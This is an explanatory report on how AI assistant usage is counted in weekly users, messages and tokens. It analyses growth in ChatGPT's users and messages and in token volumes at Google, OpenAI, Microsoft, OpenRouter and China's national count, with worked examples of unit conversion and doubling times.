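# Growth in daily queries and token volumes handled by AI assistants

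## What do the usage figures count, and who reports them?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish figures on how much people use their assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, respectively), but irregularly and without a common standard. Some figures count people per week or per month, some count messages per day, and others count tokens per minute or per month. Figures that look comparable often count different things, and the same product can grow slowly in one unit and very fast in another.

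### Users, messages and tokens

A "user" in these figures is nearly always an active account. Weekly active users are the accounts that used a product at least once in a week, and monthly active users are those that used it at least once in a month. The monthly count is always at least as large as the weekly one, and the gap depends on how many people use the product only occasionally. If 100 people use an assistant every day and another 100 use it once every 30 days, on scattered dates, it has 200 monthly users but only about 123 weekly ones. OpenAI usually reports weekly users for ChatGPT and Google usually reports monthly users for Gemini, so comparing the two headline numbers directly makes Gemini look larger relative to ChatGPT than it is. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) used monthly users for both when it compared their recent growth.

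The figures also count accounts rather than people, so someone with separate work and private logins counts twice, and a family that shares a login counts once. An account needs only one use in the period to count as "active". Meta reports a billion monthly users for Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Epoch AI could not tell how many of them chose to use it and how many set it off once by accident. In Epoch AI's own US survey, Meta AI was far behind ChatGPT and Gemini, though Meta's strength lies mostly outside the US.

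A message, or prompt, is one input that a user sends to an assistant. The assistant's replies do not count, and a conversation usually contains several messages. A search query (one request to a search engine) is a different unit, since a person may need several queries to find what they could with one message, or several messages to find what they could with one query.

Tokens are the units of text, image or sound that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English text of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. The ratio is different in other languages, and different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Input tokens are what the model receives, including files, images and formatting as well as typed words. Output tokens are what it writes. For a reasoning model, they also include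 the intermediate steps it works through before it answers, even if the user never sees them.

### One chat in three units

One person might ask an assistant for a soup recipe, then send three follow-ups asking it to make the soup spicier, scale the recipe up for six, and write a shopping list. In this example, each message is 30 tokens long and each reply is 300.

| Message | Tokens the model reads | Tokens the model writes |
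|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300 |
| 2 | 360 | 300 |
| 3 | 690 | 300 |
| 4 | 1,020 | 300 |
| Total | 2,100 | 1,200 |

The chat adds one weekly active user, one monthly active user, four messages and 3,300 tokens to the usage figures. The person and the assistant together wrote only 1,320 tokens, about 990 words, of which the person typed about 90.

The remaining tokens come from rereading earlier turns. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the software has to supply the earlier turns again each time. OpenAI's developer guide describes this arrangement and adds that the company bills all the earlier input tokens again even when its own servers keep track of the conversation. Companies can cache the repeated part, which makes it cheaper to reread. A published token total may or may not include cached tokens, and readers often can't tell.

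Because the model processes the earlier conversation again with each new message, token counts grow faster than message counts as chats get longer. If a chat has *n* messages of *m* tokens each, and replies of *r* tokens, the total is (*m* + *r*) × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2. Doubling the chat from four messages to eight would raise the total from 3,300 tokens to 11,880, or 3.6 times as many. This is only a sketch, since real products shorten long histories and add their own instructions. Hidden reasoning also raises token counts relative to message counts. If the model in the four-message chat wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, and the software did not send them back with the next message, the total would rise from 3,300 to 7,300 even though the person typed the same words.

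### Whose use a figure covers

Most of the detailed data on ChatGPT covers consumer plans, which individuals sign up for themselves. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of statistics, draws on messages from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out accounts run by employers and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The company warns that business and technical uses are therefore probably underrepresented. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) gives the same warning about use in workplaces and in education. The missing usage may well be growing faster, since coding tools use a great many tokens per person.

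Usage is also split between a company's own products and its API, the paid interface that other companies' software uses to call a model directly. If a bank builds a customer service bot on OpenAI's API, the bot's traffic adds to OpenAI's API tokens, but the bank's customers do not become ChatGPT users. Dividing API tokens by ChatGPT users therefore doesn't give tokens per user.

Google publishes the widest measure. In 2025 the AI newsletter Interconnects reproduced a slide from Google's annual developer conference that showed how many tokens the company processed each month across all its AI products and interfaces. The total covers text, images, sound and video. It also includes the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results, so someone who types a search query can add to the count without opening Gemini.

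### Where the figures come from

Keynote slides like Google's are the least constrained source. The company picks the measure, the period and the announcement date, and it wants to impress an audience of developers and investors. It usually doesn't define its terms closely, and it doesn't have to publish the same number again next year. Most of the figures are probably accurate, but companies tend to drop a measure once it stops growing, so public series are likely to show stronger growth than complete ones would.

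Executives also give usage figures to investors on earnings calls. Investors have more reason to complain if a number is wrong, but executives still choose which numbers to share. In spring 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company had processed over 100 trillion tokens in the quarter, including a record 50 trillion in the last month, as Interconnects reported. The other two months therefore averaged about 25 trillion each. Microsoft's annual rate was 600 trillion tokens based on the last month, but 400 trillion based on the whole quarter.

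Other figures reach the public through the press, either because a company gives them to a reporter or because someone leaks them. Leaks are valuable because they can reveal numbers the company would have preferred to keep private. But press reports tend to omit details, such as whether a figure is weekly or monthly and whether it includes business accounts, and reporters can rarely check the figure against the company's records.

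Companies are more careful in the documents they file with regulators, but these need not include the usage figures that outsiders want. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. It mostly covers revenue, losses and governance, with few concrete product figures, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo highlights the 11,900 customers above the $100,000 mark, which is a sensible measure for a company that sells to businesses but cannot be compared with ChatGPT's weekly users.

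The best evidence on what people do with assistants comes from research on a company's internal logs. The main example is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI. Logs record what people did, whereas surveys depend on what people remember and admit to, and Chatterji and colleagues cite evidence that such self-reports are biased. But outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the raw logs, and the samples exclude some users and conversations. For its Signals data, OpenAI drew 100,000 conversations a month as of early 2026, according to its *Download data and methodology*. It left out people who had opted out of model training, people who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts.

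Samples of this kind measure shares well but totals poorly. In OpenAI's quarterly analysis for early 2026, Japan rose from 43rd to 35th place in messages per person. That ranking compares Japan with other countries without giving the number of messages sent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* follows 0.1% of the accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. It can show how a person's use changes in the months after signing up, but not how much traffic ChatGPT handles.

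Outside firms estimate usage without the companies' help. Similarweb estimates visits to websites, and other firms track phone apps. These firms apply one method to every competitor, which is an advantage, but they miss some traffic and so can understate growth. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times between November 2024 and November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled over a similar period. The likely explanation is that people moved from the website to the phone app, which Similarweb's web figures do not capture.

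Gateways are services that pass developers' requests to many different companies' models. OpenRouter is the largest source of public data among them, but its data cover only the traffic it routes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that OpenRouter handled a little over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, against about 8.6 trillion on OpenAI's API alone. Nothing that people type into the ChatGPT or Gemini apps passes through OpenRouter. The paper calls OpenRouter's view of developers' habits "particularly comprehensive", and the data are useful for seeing which models developers switch to and how their requests are changing, but they are a poor guide to the size of the market.

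The EU's Digital Services Act sets the measure and timing of one usage figure that OpenAI publishes. Search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and those with 45 million or more can face stricter rules. This gives companies an incentive to report low numbers rather than high ones. The European Commission placed ChatGPT under the stricter rules on 31 August 2026, with compliance due by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. It covers only ChatGPT's online search features, and OpenAI warns readers not to rely on it for any other purpose.

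As far as the public record shows, no outside auditor has certified any of these user, message or token counts. The closest US equivalent is guidance issued in 2020 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The SEC expects public companies to define a performance measure, explain how they calculate it and state why it is useful to investors, according to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020). The examples in Mondaq's *SEC issues MD&A guidance* include daily and monthly active users. The SEC also asks companies to consider whether they have effective controls over such numbers, but these are internal checks and fall well short of an audit. The guidance applies to management's commentary in company filings, so it does not cover keynote slides or private companies' blog posts.

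### Converting units and measuring growth

Companies quote rates per second, minute, day, month or quarter, so readers have to convert them to one unit to compare them. ChatGPT's rate of 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025 is about 29,000 a second, a figure that UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* also gives. One billion tokens a minute is about 43 trillion in 30 days. The 8.6 trillion tokens a day on OpenAI's API are about 6 billion a minute.

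Published conversions are worth checking. Interconnects converted 5 trillion Google searches a year to "around 100K" a second, but the correct figure is nearly 160,000. The same article discusses a February 2024 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 133 billion tokens a day, or 4 trillion in 30 days. Interconnects also gets 4 trillion, although it states the rule backwards (three quarters of a token per word), and then compares the result with Google's monthly total. But Altman's figure covers only the words generated, whereas Google's covers all tokens processed, which presumably includes input. In the soup chat, output made up 1,200 of the 3,300 tokens. If real traffic had the same proportions, the comparison would understate OpenAI's volume almost threefold.

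For growth, the handiest measure is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at a given rate:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. If a quantity grows steadily and doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t* ÷ *T* in *t* months. Taking logarithms and solving for *T* gives the formula.

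Here is an invented assistant, measured twice, 12 months apart:

| Measure | Start | End | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly active users | 10 million | 15 million | 1.5× | 20.5 months |
| Messages per day | 40 million | 100 million | 2.5× | 9.1 months |
| Tokens per day | 20 billion | 200 billion | 10× | 3.6 months |

For messages, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 ÷ ln 2.5, or 8.32 ÷ 0.916, which is 9.1 months. All three rows describe the same product over the same year. Its reach, or number of users, grew by half. Its intensity, or how much each person uses it, grew from 4 messages per user per day to about 6.7, and tokens per message rose from 500 to 2,000. Multiplied together, these three factors (1.5 × 1.67 × 4) give the tenfold growth in tokens.

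The formula uses only two data points, so an error in either changes the result. Companies often announce round numbers preceded by "over". If "over 100 million" messages meant 110 million, the doubling time drops from 9.1 months to 8.2. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes steady growth. Suppose the invented assistant had already reached 80 million messages a day after six months. Then messages doubled in the first half of the year, but at the second half's growth rate, doubling would take nearly 19 months.

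## How fast have ChatGPT's users and messages grown?

ChatGPT's users and messages both multiplied quickly until late 2025, but the number of weekly users has grown much more slowly since then. OpenAI does not seem to have published a daily message total for any date after July 2025, so later growth in messages is uncertain.

### The 2.5 billion messages a day

OpenAI reported in July 2025 that ChatGPT users sent more than 2.5 billion prompts a day worldwide, including more than 330 million (about 13%) from the US. Axios' *Altman plans D.C. push to "democratize" AI economic benefits* (2025) first published the figures on 21 July, just before Sam Altman went to Washington to argue that AI was already making Americans more productive. OpenAI (2025) published the same numbers on its own site the next day, along with a note on productivity by its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Neither source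 specified which plans the total covered or which days it averaged.

That September, Chatterji and colleagues published a paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) that filled in much of this. It covers ChatGPT's consumer plans from launch in November 2022 to July 2025. To find out what people use ChatGPT for, the researchers had software sort a representative sample of conversations by topic, so that nobody on the team read the messages. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million, presumably because it counts everything the study drew on.

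The paper also reports daily message volumes, averaged over a week near the end of June in each year. According to the article *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, users sent about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and over 2.6 billion in June 2025. Daily volume grew 5.8 times in a year, doubling about every 4.7 months.

eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives the paper's weekly figures for July 2025: 18 billion messages from 700 million users. This works out at 2.57 billion a day, which agrees with what OpenAI told Axios. It isn't an independent check, since both numbers come from OpenAI's own records and Chatterji had a hand in both publications. But it does show that consumer plans alone account for 2.5 billion messages a day, so messages from business accounts would come on top.

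Dividing 18 billion weekly messages by 700 million users gives about 26 messages per user per week, or 3.7 a day. Using only the July announcement gives 35 a week, about a third too many, because Axios paired the 2.5 billion daily messages with "more than 500 million" weekly users, a count that OpenAI had already reached in March.

Most of the growth came from messages unrelated to work. Chatterji and colleagues found that their share rose from 53% to more than 70%. Applied to the daily totals, these shares mean that non-work messages grew more than sevenfold, from about 240 million a day to at least 1.8 billion. Work messages, not counting those from employers' accounts, grew less than fourfold, from about 210 million a day to at most 780 million.

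### Weekly users

OpenAI has announced user counts more often than message counts. In October 2025, Altman told the company's developer conference that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023 (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives a count of 500 million for the end of March 2025. The figures for 2026 come from BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The last two columns compare each count with the one above it.

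| Date | Weekly users | Source | Users added per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | Willison | | |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | Digital Watch | 24 million | 7 months |
| Early October 2025 | 800 million | Willison | 48 million | 9 months |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | BNN Bloomberg | 21 million | 28 months |
| End of July 2026 | 1 billion ("active users") | BNN Bloomberg | 20 million | 34 months |
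| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI | 100 million | 7.5 months |

ChatGPT's user count rose eightfold between November 2023 and October 2025, doubling every 7 to 8 months. It then rose by half in just under 12 months, to September 2026, a doubling time of about 20 months. Percentage growth normally slows somewhat for a product this large, because the same number of new users is a smaller fraction of the total. But ChatGPT also added fewer than half as many users per month between October 2025 and July 2026 as in the preceding six months.

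Doubling times calculated over long periods are more reliable than those in single rows, because rounding in the counts affects them less. For example, if the February count was actually 930 million, the doubling time from February to July would be 49 months instead of 34.

The slowdown made OpenAI miss a target. GZERO Media's *Can OpenAI reach 1 billion users* reported that in late 2024 the company wanted to grow from 250 million users to 1 billion within a year. The target looked achievable for a while, because the count had doubled to 500 million by the end of March 2025. Even at the somewhat slower pace of the next six months, ChatGPT would have reached 1 billion around New Year 2026.

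ChatGPT came close to 900 million weekly users soon after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, according to Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*. Growth then nearly stopped. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) still gave the count as "more than 900 million" and promised that a billion would come soon. On 28 July, The Information (2026) reported, citing figures OpenAI had shared internally, that ChatGPT was just short of a billion, seven months after the company had hoped to get there. Stronger competition, which BNN Bloomberg mentions, probably played a part, but ChatGPT may also have been running out of people who were easy to win over.

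### Did OpenAI change the measure?

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced in a blog post by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, that its models had reached more than 1 billion "active users". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit* reported the wording. Earlier announcements had counted "weekly active users" of ChatGPT, but this one didn't specify a period or name ChatGPT. BNN Bloomberg reported that the figure covered all of OpenAI's interfaces, including Codex and ChatGPT Work, which connects to other applications. OpenAI could have reported a billion even if it had missed its target, by counting monthly users or combining several products.

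OpenAI is unlikely to have switched to counting monthly users. *ChatGPT Has One Billion Users* (McIntyre, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's app alone already had a billion monthly users in May, so reaching a billion monthly users would not have been new in late July. The leaked weekly count was just under a billion three days before Friar's post, which is consistent with Friar's figure also being weekly. OpenAI also returned to the weekly wording in *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, a post about advertising that gives ChatGPT "more than 1 billion weekly active users".

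ChatGPT's estimated growth changes little if the 1.2 billion figure includes users of other products. OpenAI's September recap leaves this unclear, referring to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". But a Chinese news report, Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), gives over 1.2 billion for ChatGPT itself and lists ChatGPT Work and Codex separately, at over 35 million. It also treats July's billion as an earlier value of the same weekly count. Even if the 1.2 billion included all 35 million, and none of them also used ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT would still have 1.165 billion weekly users, and the doubling time since October 2025 would be 22 months rather than 20.

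The measure probably stayed the same, but the jump between July and September is odd. ChatGPT had been adding about 20 million users a month, then apparently added 200 million in two months. Students returning from summer holidays could explain part of it. So could an unannounced change in who counts as active, such as including more people who use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI's announcements don't define "active" precisely enough to rule this out.

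Growth may have slowed again by November. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that OpenAI's consumer product lead, Adam Fry, again gave the figure as 1.2 billion on 2 November. At the pace of the previous two months, it would have passed 1.3 billion by then, though Fry may have been repeating the September number.

### More users, or more use per user?

The 5.8-fold rise in ChatGPT messages between June 2024 and June 2025 appears to come more from growth in the number of users than from each user sending more messages. The split depends on the number of users in June 2024, which has to be estimated. If the number of users grew steadily from 100 million in November 2023 to 250 million in late 2024, it was about 175 million in June 2024. It would then have grown about 4 times over the following year, while weekly messages per user grew about 1.4 times, from about 18 to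 26. If ChatGPT had 200 million users in June 2024, the increases would be 3.5 times and 1.6 times.

Data from outside OpenAI show the same trend. *Answering Without Referring* (Shi, Zhu and Gu, 2026) uses the measurement firm Comscore's records of desktop browsing in a panel of roughly 170,000 to 240,000 US households a month. It counts sessions rather than messages. A session is a run of page loads from one ChatGPT conversation, and a new session begins if the household returns to that conversation after more than an hour.

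Sessions per active household (counting all households in the panel that month, whether or not they used ChatGPT) grew 3.0-fold between October 2024 and July 2025. To see why, let *a* be the share of households that had at least one session and *q* the average number of sessions among those households. Sessions per active household are then *a* × *q*, and the increase has three parts:

- reach: the rise in *a*, times the old *q*
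- activity: the rise in *q*, times the old *a*
- interaction: the rise in *a*, times the rise in *q*

Shi and colleagues attribute 65.5% of the growth to reach, 14.9% to activity and 19.6% to interaction. The growth in *a* and *q* follows from these shares. Tripling is an increase of 200%, and 65.5% of 200% is 131%, so reach grew to 2.31 times its starting level. By the same method, activity grew to 1.30 times its starting level. Multiplying 2.31 by 1.30 gives 3.0, which matches the tripling.

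Suppose, in round numbers, that 100 households out of 1,000 used ChatGPT at the start, with 10 sessions each, and that 231 did so at the end, with 13 each. Total sessions rise from 1,000 to 3,003. The 131 new households would have added 1,310 sessions at the old rate, and the original 100 add 300 by using ChatGPT more. The remaining 393 sessions are the interaction term, the extra three from each new household. They depend on both increases, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Even if all 393 were attributed to activity, reach would still account for nearly two thirds of the growth.

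The result depends on which households count as reached. In the July 2026 version of the paper, the share of households visiting ChatGPT at all rose only 1.7 times, from about 4.6% to a peak near 7.9%. On that measure, sessions per visiting household must have grown about 1.75 times, so heavier use per household would have contributed about as much as the spread to more households. It's unclear why the number of households with a recorded session grew so much faster than the number with a visit.

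The panel also leaves out phone use and the rest of the world. It counts each session once, however many messages it contains, so longer conversations don't appear as growth. The researchers could count messages properly only for July 2025, when 6,056 logged-in users sent 184,030. That is about 30 each for the month, far below 26 a week. The two averages are compatible because the panel misses these users' phone messages and includes people who used ChatGPT only once that month.

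### Do people use ChatGPT more over time?

The average number of messages per user can rise because each person sends more or the mix of users changes. To distinguish between these causes, researchers follow cohorts, groups of people who signed up at about the same time. According to eDiscovery Today's summary of the NBER study, existing cohorts became more active as the models improved and people found new uses for them. But *What do people actually use ChatGPT for* reports that growth in use was levelling off among people who had been on ChatGPT longest.

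Newer users have continued to increase their use. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. The company compared each person's messages over the latest 28 days with those from their first 28 days. Its 0.1% sample covers accounts opened from 15 October 2025, and the data end on 31 May 2026. Only accounts opened by the end of November could have reached six months, so the 50% figure is based on about six weeks of sign-ups.

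OpenAI also excluded people who sent no messages for 28 days after opening an account. Its description doesn't say clearly how the average treats people who used ChatGPT and then stopped, and this could matter a lot. If ten people start out sending two messages a day, and six months later five have left and the other five send three a day, use among those who stayed is up 50%, but the group's total has fallen from 20 messages a day to 15. OpenAI's finding is good evidence that people who keep using ChatGPT come to use it more. It doesn't show that messages per user across all of ChatGPT rose by 50%, because new people keep joining at the lower starting rate.

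Newer users also differ from early ones. Among users whose names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. By June 2026, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English. If newer users send fewer messages than early ones did, the average number of messages per user could stay flat even while each person's use increases.

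A newer message total would settle this, but OpenAI has since released only other kinds of usage figures. For example, Sacra reports that Fry said in November 2026 that users generated 1.5 billion images a week and that 250 million people a week used dictation or voice conversations. If the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026 still sent 26 messages a week each, they would have sent about 4.5 billion a day, or about 6.7 billion if they each sent 50% more. These figures are illustrations, and the true number could fall outside this range.

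The number of messages sent to ChatGPT has almost certainly stopped doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, ChatGPT would have handled about 23 billion messages a day by the end of September 2026. The average user would have had to send around 135 a week, five times as many as in mid-2025.

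## How fast have token volumes grown, and why faster than use?

Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024 and 3,200 trillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many. By comparison, ChatGPT's daily messages rose 5.8-fold in the year to June 2025. Token counts can grow much faster than messages because models now read and write far more for each request, and because features such as AI summaries in Search use tokens without anyone sending a message to an assistant.

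### Google's monthly total

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announces the company's total token volume across all its surfaces at developer conferences and on some earnings calls. The first two figures below come from Pichai (2025, *Google I/O 2025*), the third from Google (2025), the fourth from Pichai (2025) and the last from Pichai (2026, *I/O 2026*). The last three columns compare each figure with the one above it, using the months of the announcements.

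| Announced | Tokens per month | Growth | Added per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (given a year later) | 9.7 trillion | | | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 49× | 39 trillion | 2.1 months |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | 2.0× | 250 trillion | 1.9 months |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | 1.3× | 107 trillion | 7.4 months |
| May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | 2.5× | 271 trillion | 5.4 months |

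In October 2025, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* pointed out that growth had slowed, which Pichai's presentation did not show. Growth had picked up again by May 2026, when the monthly total was 3.2 quadrillion tokens. At the July-to-October rate, it would have reached only about 2.5 quadrillion. Annual growth still fell, from about 50-fold in the year to May 2025 to more than 20-fold in the year to October 2025 and about 7-fold in the year to May 2026.

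The early growth was partly due to a low starting point. AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, launched in 2024 and had 1.5 billion users a year later, so they contributed little or nothing to the 9.7 trillion. Search may also explain why the total doubled between May and July 2025. In May, Google opened AI Mode, a conversational version of Search, to everyone in the US and began using its Gemini 2.5 models in US Search.

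Google does not seem to have updated its total across all surfaces since May 2026. Pichai (2026) gave only the API figure in July's *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

### Google's API

Google has reported its API traffic every quarter since October 2025. The February and April figures come from *Q4 earnings call* (Pichai) and *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), and the latest comes from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

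| Announced | Tokens per minute | Tokens per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 billion | 0.30 quadrillion |
| February 2026 | over 10 billion | 0.43 quadrillion |
| April 2026 | over 16 billion | 0.69 quadrillion |
| May 2026 | about 19 billion | 0.82 quadrillion |
| July 2026 | about 22 billion | 0.95 quadrillion |
| October 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 1.38 quadrillion |

API traffic grew about 4.6 times in the year to October 2026, doubling every 5.5 months. It had grown much faster before that. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts it at about 8.3 trillion tokens a month in December 2024, which implies a 52-fold rise by the February 2026 announcement. (Tunguz calls the later figure of 430 trillion "annualized", but 10 billion a minute is 432 trillion a *month*.)

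The API handles only about a quarter of Google's tokens. At 19 billion tokens a minute, it processes 821 trillion in 30 days, compared with the monthly total of 3.2 quadrillion announced at the same event. This assumes that the total includes API traffic, which it probably does, since Pichai described the total in 2025 as covering "our products and APIs".

On the same assumption, the API's share was 23% in October 2025 and 26% in May 2026. The total rose by 1.9 quadrillion tokens between those dates, and the API contributed about 0.5 quadrillion of that. The rest, nearly three quarters, therefore came from elsewhere, such as Search, the Gemini app and Google's own staff.

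### OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenRouter

OpenAI's API handled about 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in spring 2026, so its volume was doubling every four to five months. The spring figure is close to Google's 16 billion in April.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a token total for ChatGPT. The soup chat described earlier used 825 tokens per message, or 1,825 with hidden reasoning. At those rates, ChatGPT's 2.57 billion daily messages in July 2025 would have used between 2.1 and 4.7 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's API was handling 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025. The API may well process more tokens than ChatGPT, although the ChatGPT estimate is based on an invented chat.

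Microsoft's figures are harder to use. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an analysis from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, says Microsoft processed over 500 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025. Satya Nadella had reported 100 trillion for January to March, so Microsoft would have had to process over 400 trillion, more than four times as many, from April to June. The 500 trillion may cover a longer period.

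Microsoft and Google have reported how many customers pass a certain level of token use, and the two thresholds are about the same. Tunguz reports that Microsoft had over 250 customers on course to use more than 1 trillion tokens in a year. Pichai told investors that nearly 350 Google customers passed 100 billion in December 2025 alone, a rate of 1.2 trillion a year. Tunguz calls Microsoft's threshold ten times higher than Google's, but that compares a yearly figure with a monthly one.

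By late July 2026, Chinese models had processed more tokens than American ones for 13 straight weeks on OpenRouter, the gateway that passed on a little over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) adds that Chinese models took all top five places. This is good evidence of what developers who use a gateway prefer, but OpenRouter carries too little traffic to show which country's models lead overall.

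Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable total for Claude.

### China's national count

China has an official national count. The National Data Administration put daily use at 100 billion tokens in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *China's daily AI token usage surges past 140 trillion* (2026). The count had passed 500 trillion by June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). People's Daily's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) gives the same number without naming who compiled it. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave it as the latest figure in mid-November.

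China's official figures for token use in 2025 do not fit together well. The Fujian provincial government (2026) reports that officials described growth that year, from just over 1 trillion tokens a day to 100 trillion, as "exponential". CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports that an official survey put the year's total at 21.1 quadrillion, an average of 58 trillion a day. Steady exponential growth over that range would average (100 − 1) ÷ ln 100, or 21.5 trillion a day, and even linear growth would average only about 50 trillion. Either most of the rise came early in the year, or the daily and annual figures count different things.

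Figures from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, raise another problem. Its Doubao models handled 12.7 trillion tokens a day in March 2025 and more than 30 trillion that September, according to Fortune. By March 2026 they handled over 120 trillion, double the level of three months before, according to TechNode (2026). TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026) gives the June figure. Subtracting Doubao from the national count leaves everyone else in China:

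| Tokens per day | National count | Doubao | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 100 trillion | about 60 trillion | 40 trillion |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | 120 trillion | 20 trillion |
| June 2026 | 500 trillion | 180 trillion | 320 trillion |

Subtracting Doubao's tokens from the national total implies that use outside Doubao halved in three months and then grew 16-fold in the next three. The subtraction is inexact because companies report figures as "over" a round number, but rounding cannot plausibly explain a swing this large. More likely, the national count began to cover more services in spring 2026, or ByteDance and the government count tokens differently. The jump from 140 to 500 trillion is therefore poor evidence of how fast Chinese use grew.

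### Why the totals cannot be ranked

At 180 trillion tokens a day, Doubao would process 5.4 quadrillion a month, well above Google's total across all its products a month earlier. The higher total doesn't necessarily mean that more people use Doubao, or that they use it more. SUFE attributes much of Doubao's volume to AI-generated video, and companies can differ in how many tokens they assign to a second of video or a page of text. They may also differ on whether to count cached tokens.

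The totals also overlap. When OpenRouter sends a developer's request to Google's API, both companies can count the same tokens. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI's figures include those tokens too. Adding the published totals would count some tokens twice and still leave out ChatGPT.

### Why tokens outrun messages

Hidden reasoning can add many tokens to each request. The Decoder cites an analysis that found Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the version before it. That figure covers one model in one analysis, so it can't be applied to all of Google's traffic. Pichai's statement that Gemini 3 Pro processed three times as many tokens a day as 2.5 Pro is harder to interpret, since the newer model may have received more requests, produced longer answers, or both.

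Inputs are also getting longer. Pichai told investors that queries in AI Mode were three times as long as traditional searches. The extra typed words add few tokens, since a search that grows from four words to twelve gains only about 11. Attached files, web pages the model reads before answering, and earlier turns of the conversation when people ask follow-up questions add more. Nearly one in six AI Mode queries used voice or images. ByteDance's cloud division credits AI video and agents for most of Doubao's recent growth.

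AI summaries in Google Search add tokens even when the person wanted only a list of links. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 417 billion a month. If a fifth of them produced a summary and each summary took 2,000 tokens to prepare (both figures are invented for illustration), the summaries would use about 167 trillion tokens a month, 17 times Google's monthly total in spring 2024.

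Agents probably have the largest effect per message. One instruction can set off many calls to the model (TechNode, 2026), and the agent rereads its earlier work at each call. The example below uses invented numbers to compare a chat question with a request to fix a software bug.

Suppose a chat question is 100 tokens long and the answer is 400. An agent begins with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 30 steps. At each step it reads everything so far, writes 300 tokens, and gets back 1,200 tokens of results from a tool, such as the output of a test. The text it has to read therefore grows by 1,500 tokens a step. Over 30 steps it reads 30 × 5,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 802,500 tokens.

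| | Chat question | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user | 1 | 1 |
| Calls to the model | 1 | 30 |
| Tokens read | 100 | 802,500 |
| Tokens written | 400 | 9,000 |
| Total tokens | 500 | 811,500 |

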